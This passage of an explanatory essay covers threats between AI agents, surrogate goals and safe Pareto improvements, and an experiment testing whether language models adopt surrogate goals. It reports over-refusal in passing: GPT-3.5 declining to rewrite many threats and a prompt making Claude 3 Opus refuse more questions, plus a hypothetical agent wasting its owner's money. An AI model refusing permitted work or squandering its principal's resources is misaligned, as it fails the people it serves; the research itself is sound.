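Many cases are also mixed. A robot with a real parcel might stay for an extra period because it has seen a user coming. A messaging service may be worth paying for but also hard to leave, so customers pay partly for the service and partly to avoid losing their contacts. One test is whether refusing to pay leaves the customer worse off than if the seller had never existed. This helps with the robot that has no errand, but it doesn't give a clear answer for a seller that has done its customers both good and harm.

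The user can avoid some of this difficulty by limiting what it pays, whatever the robot's motive. If it publishes a maximum of 10, the honest robot still backs off for 8, while an occupier that has to wait three periods can't recover the 11 it spends. The user loses only deals with honest robots that need more than 10. But an occupier that waits one period spends only 7, and a limit below 7 would also rule out the deal at 8. For booking slots that cost almost nothing to seize, no useful limit is low enough to deter occupiers.

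### Surrogate goals

Some threats will not be prevented, and a surrogate goal is meant to limit the damage they do. It is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the owner cares about. For example, a business owner could make his agent care as much about a rival burning $100 as about the rival spending $100 on advertisements against the business. The rival can then threaten to burn the money. If the agent refuses the rival's demand and the rival burns it, the owner loses nothing.

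On the bridge, the user's robot would have to dislike the occupier burning 6 as much as it dislikes having to take the detour. The occupier has the same chance of being paid as before, and carrying out its threat still costs it 6. Here are the results when the user is already waiting and the occupier demands 20:

| Outcome | Owner's gain if the threat is to stay | Owner's gain if the threat is to burn 6 | Occupier's gain with either threat |
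|---|---|---|---|
| The user pays | 70 | 70 | 15 |
| The user refuses and the occupier acts | 60 | 90 | −11 |

If the user pays half the time, the surrogate goal raises its owner's average gain from 65 to 80 by removing the harm from refusals. It doesn't prevent occupation, because the occupier still averages 2.

This works only if the occupier believes that the robot cares about the burning. Even then, the occupier is indifferent between the two threats and may still choose to stay on the bridge. To discourage this, the owner could make the robot slightly less willing to pay when the occupier threatens to stay. That would backfire if the occupier ignored the surrogate goal, since the robot would refuse more often and suffer the blockade. Unlike a policy of never paying, the surrogate goal leaves the occupier no worse off, so the occupier has no reason to resist the change.

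A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every agent at least as well off however they would have played the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate the idea with a game of chicken. The two players would struggle to agree on a compromise, because each may expect the other to swerve. Instead, they agree to play a "token" version of the game, for instance by writing their moves on paper, and commit to acting on the result.

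| Moves | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff in the token game is half the original plus 2.5. The players therefore have the same incentives as before and should make the same choices, but no result is worse for either of them. They don't need to agree on who would have swerved.

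The better payoffs come from player 2 conceding, a move it would never choose on its own. Conceding gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. When player 1 dares and player 2 swerves on paper, player 2 concedes in the real game and player 1 pays it 3 of the 8. If both dare on paper, they draw lots to decide whether both dare or both swerve in the real game, with odds that give each an average payoff of −2.

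Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that payments like these make such improvements possible in many more games. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result of the token game, an improvement exists in almost any game where one player's gain isn't always the other's loss. But an agreement that makes an occupier better off also gives more robots a reason to come. The surrogate goal in the bridge example avoids this because it leaves the occupier's payoffs unchanged.

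### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they then filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory and threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant if the owner refuses. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to measure how often the models gave in.

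They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it would ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asked a model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version. Each step was a separate conversation, so the model didn't know at the end that the original threat was harmless.
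- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses best, with the three-step procedure close behind. The simple prompt did much worse.

The researchers also wanted the models to behave normally when nobody was threatening them. An agent that cares about burning money might, for example, waste its owner's resources campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. In 1,216 scenarios where a model could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat, the three-step procedure changed the model's choices by about 1% to 5%, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The simple prompt changed them by just over 5% if the model reasoned before answering, and by more than 10% if it didn't. The prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general tests of ability, mostly because the model refused more questions. The three-step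 procedure had little or no effect on those scores.

These models are several generations old. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step procedure produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The researchers also had to adjust the prompts so that the models gave in to some threats but not to pointless ones. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a robot at a bridge could also make a counteroffer, report the occupier or wait. Because the threats were fixed text, the experiment couldn't show whether a real threatener would believe the surrogate goal was real and switch to the harmless threat.
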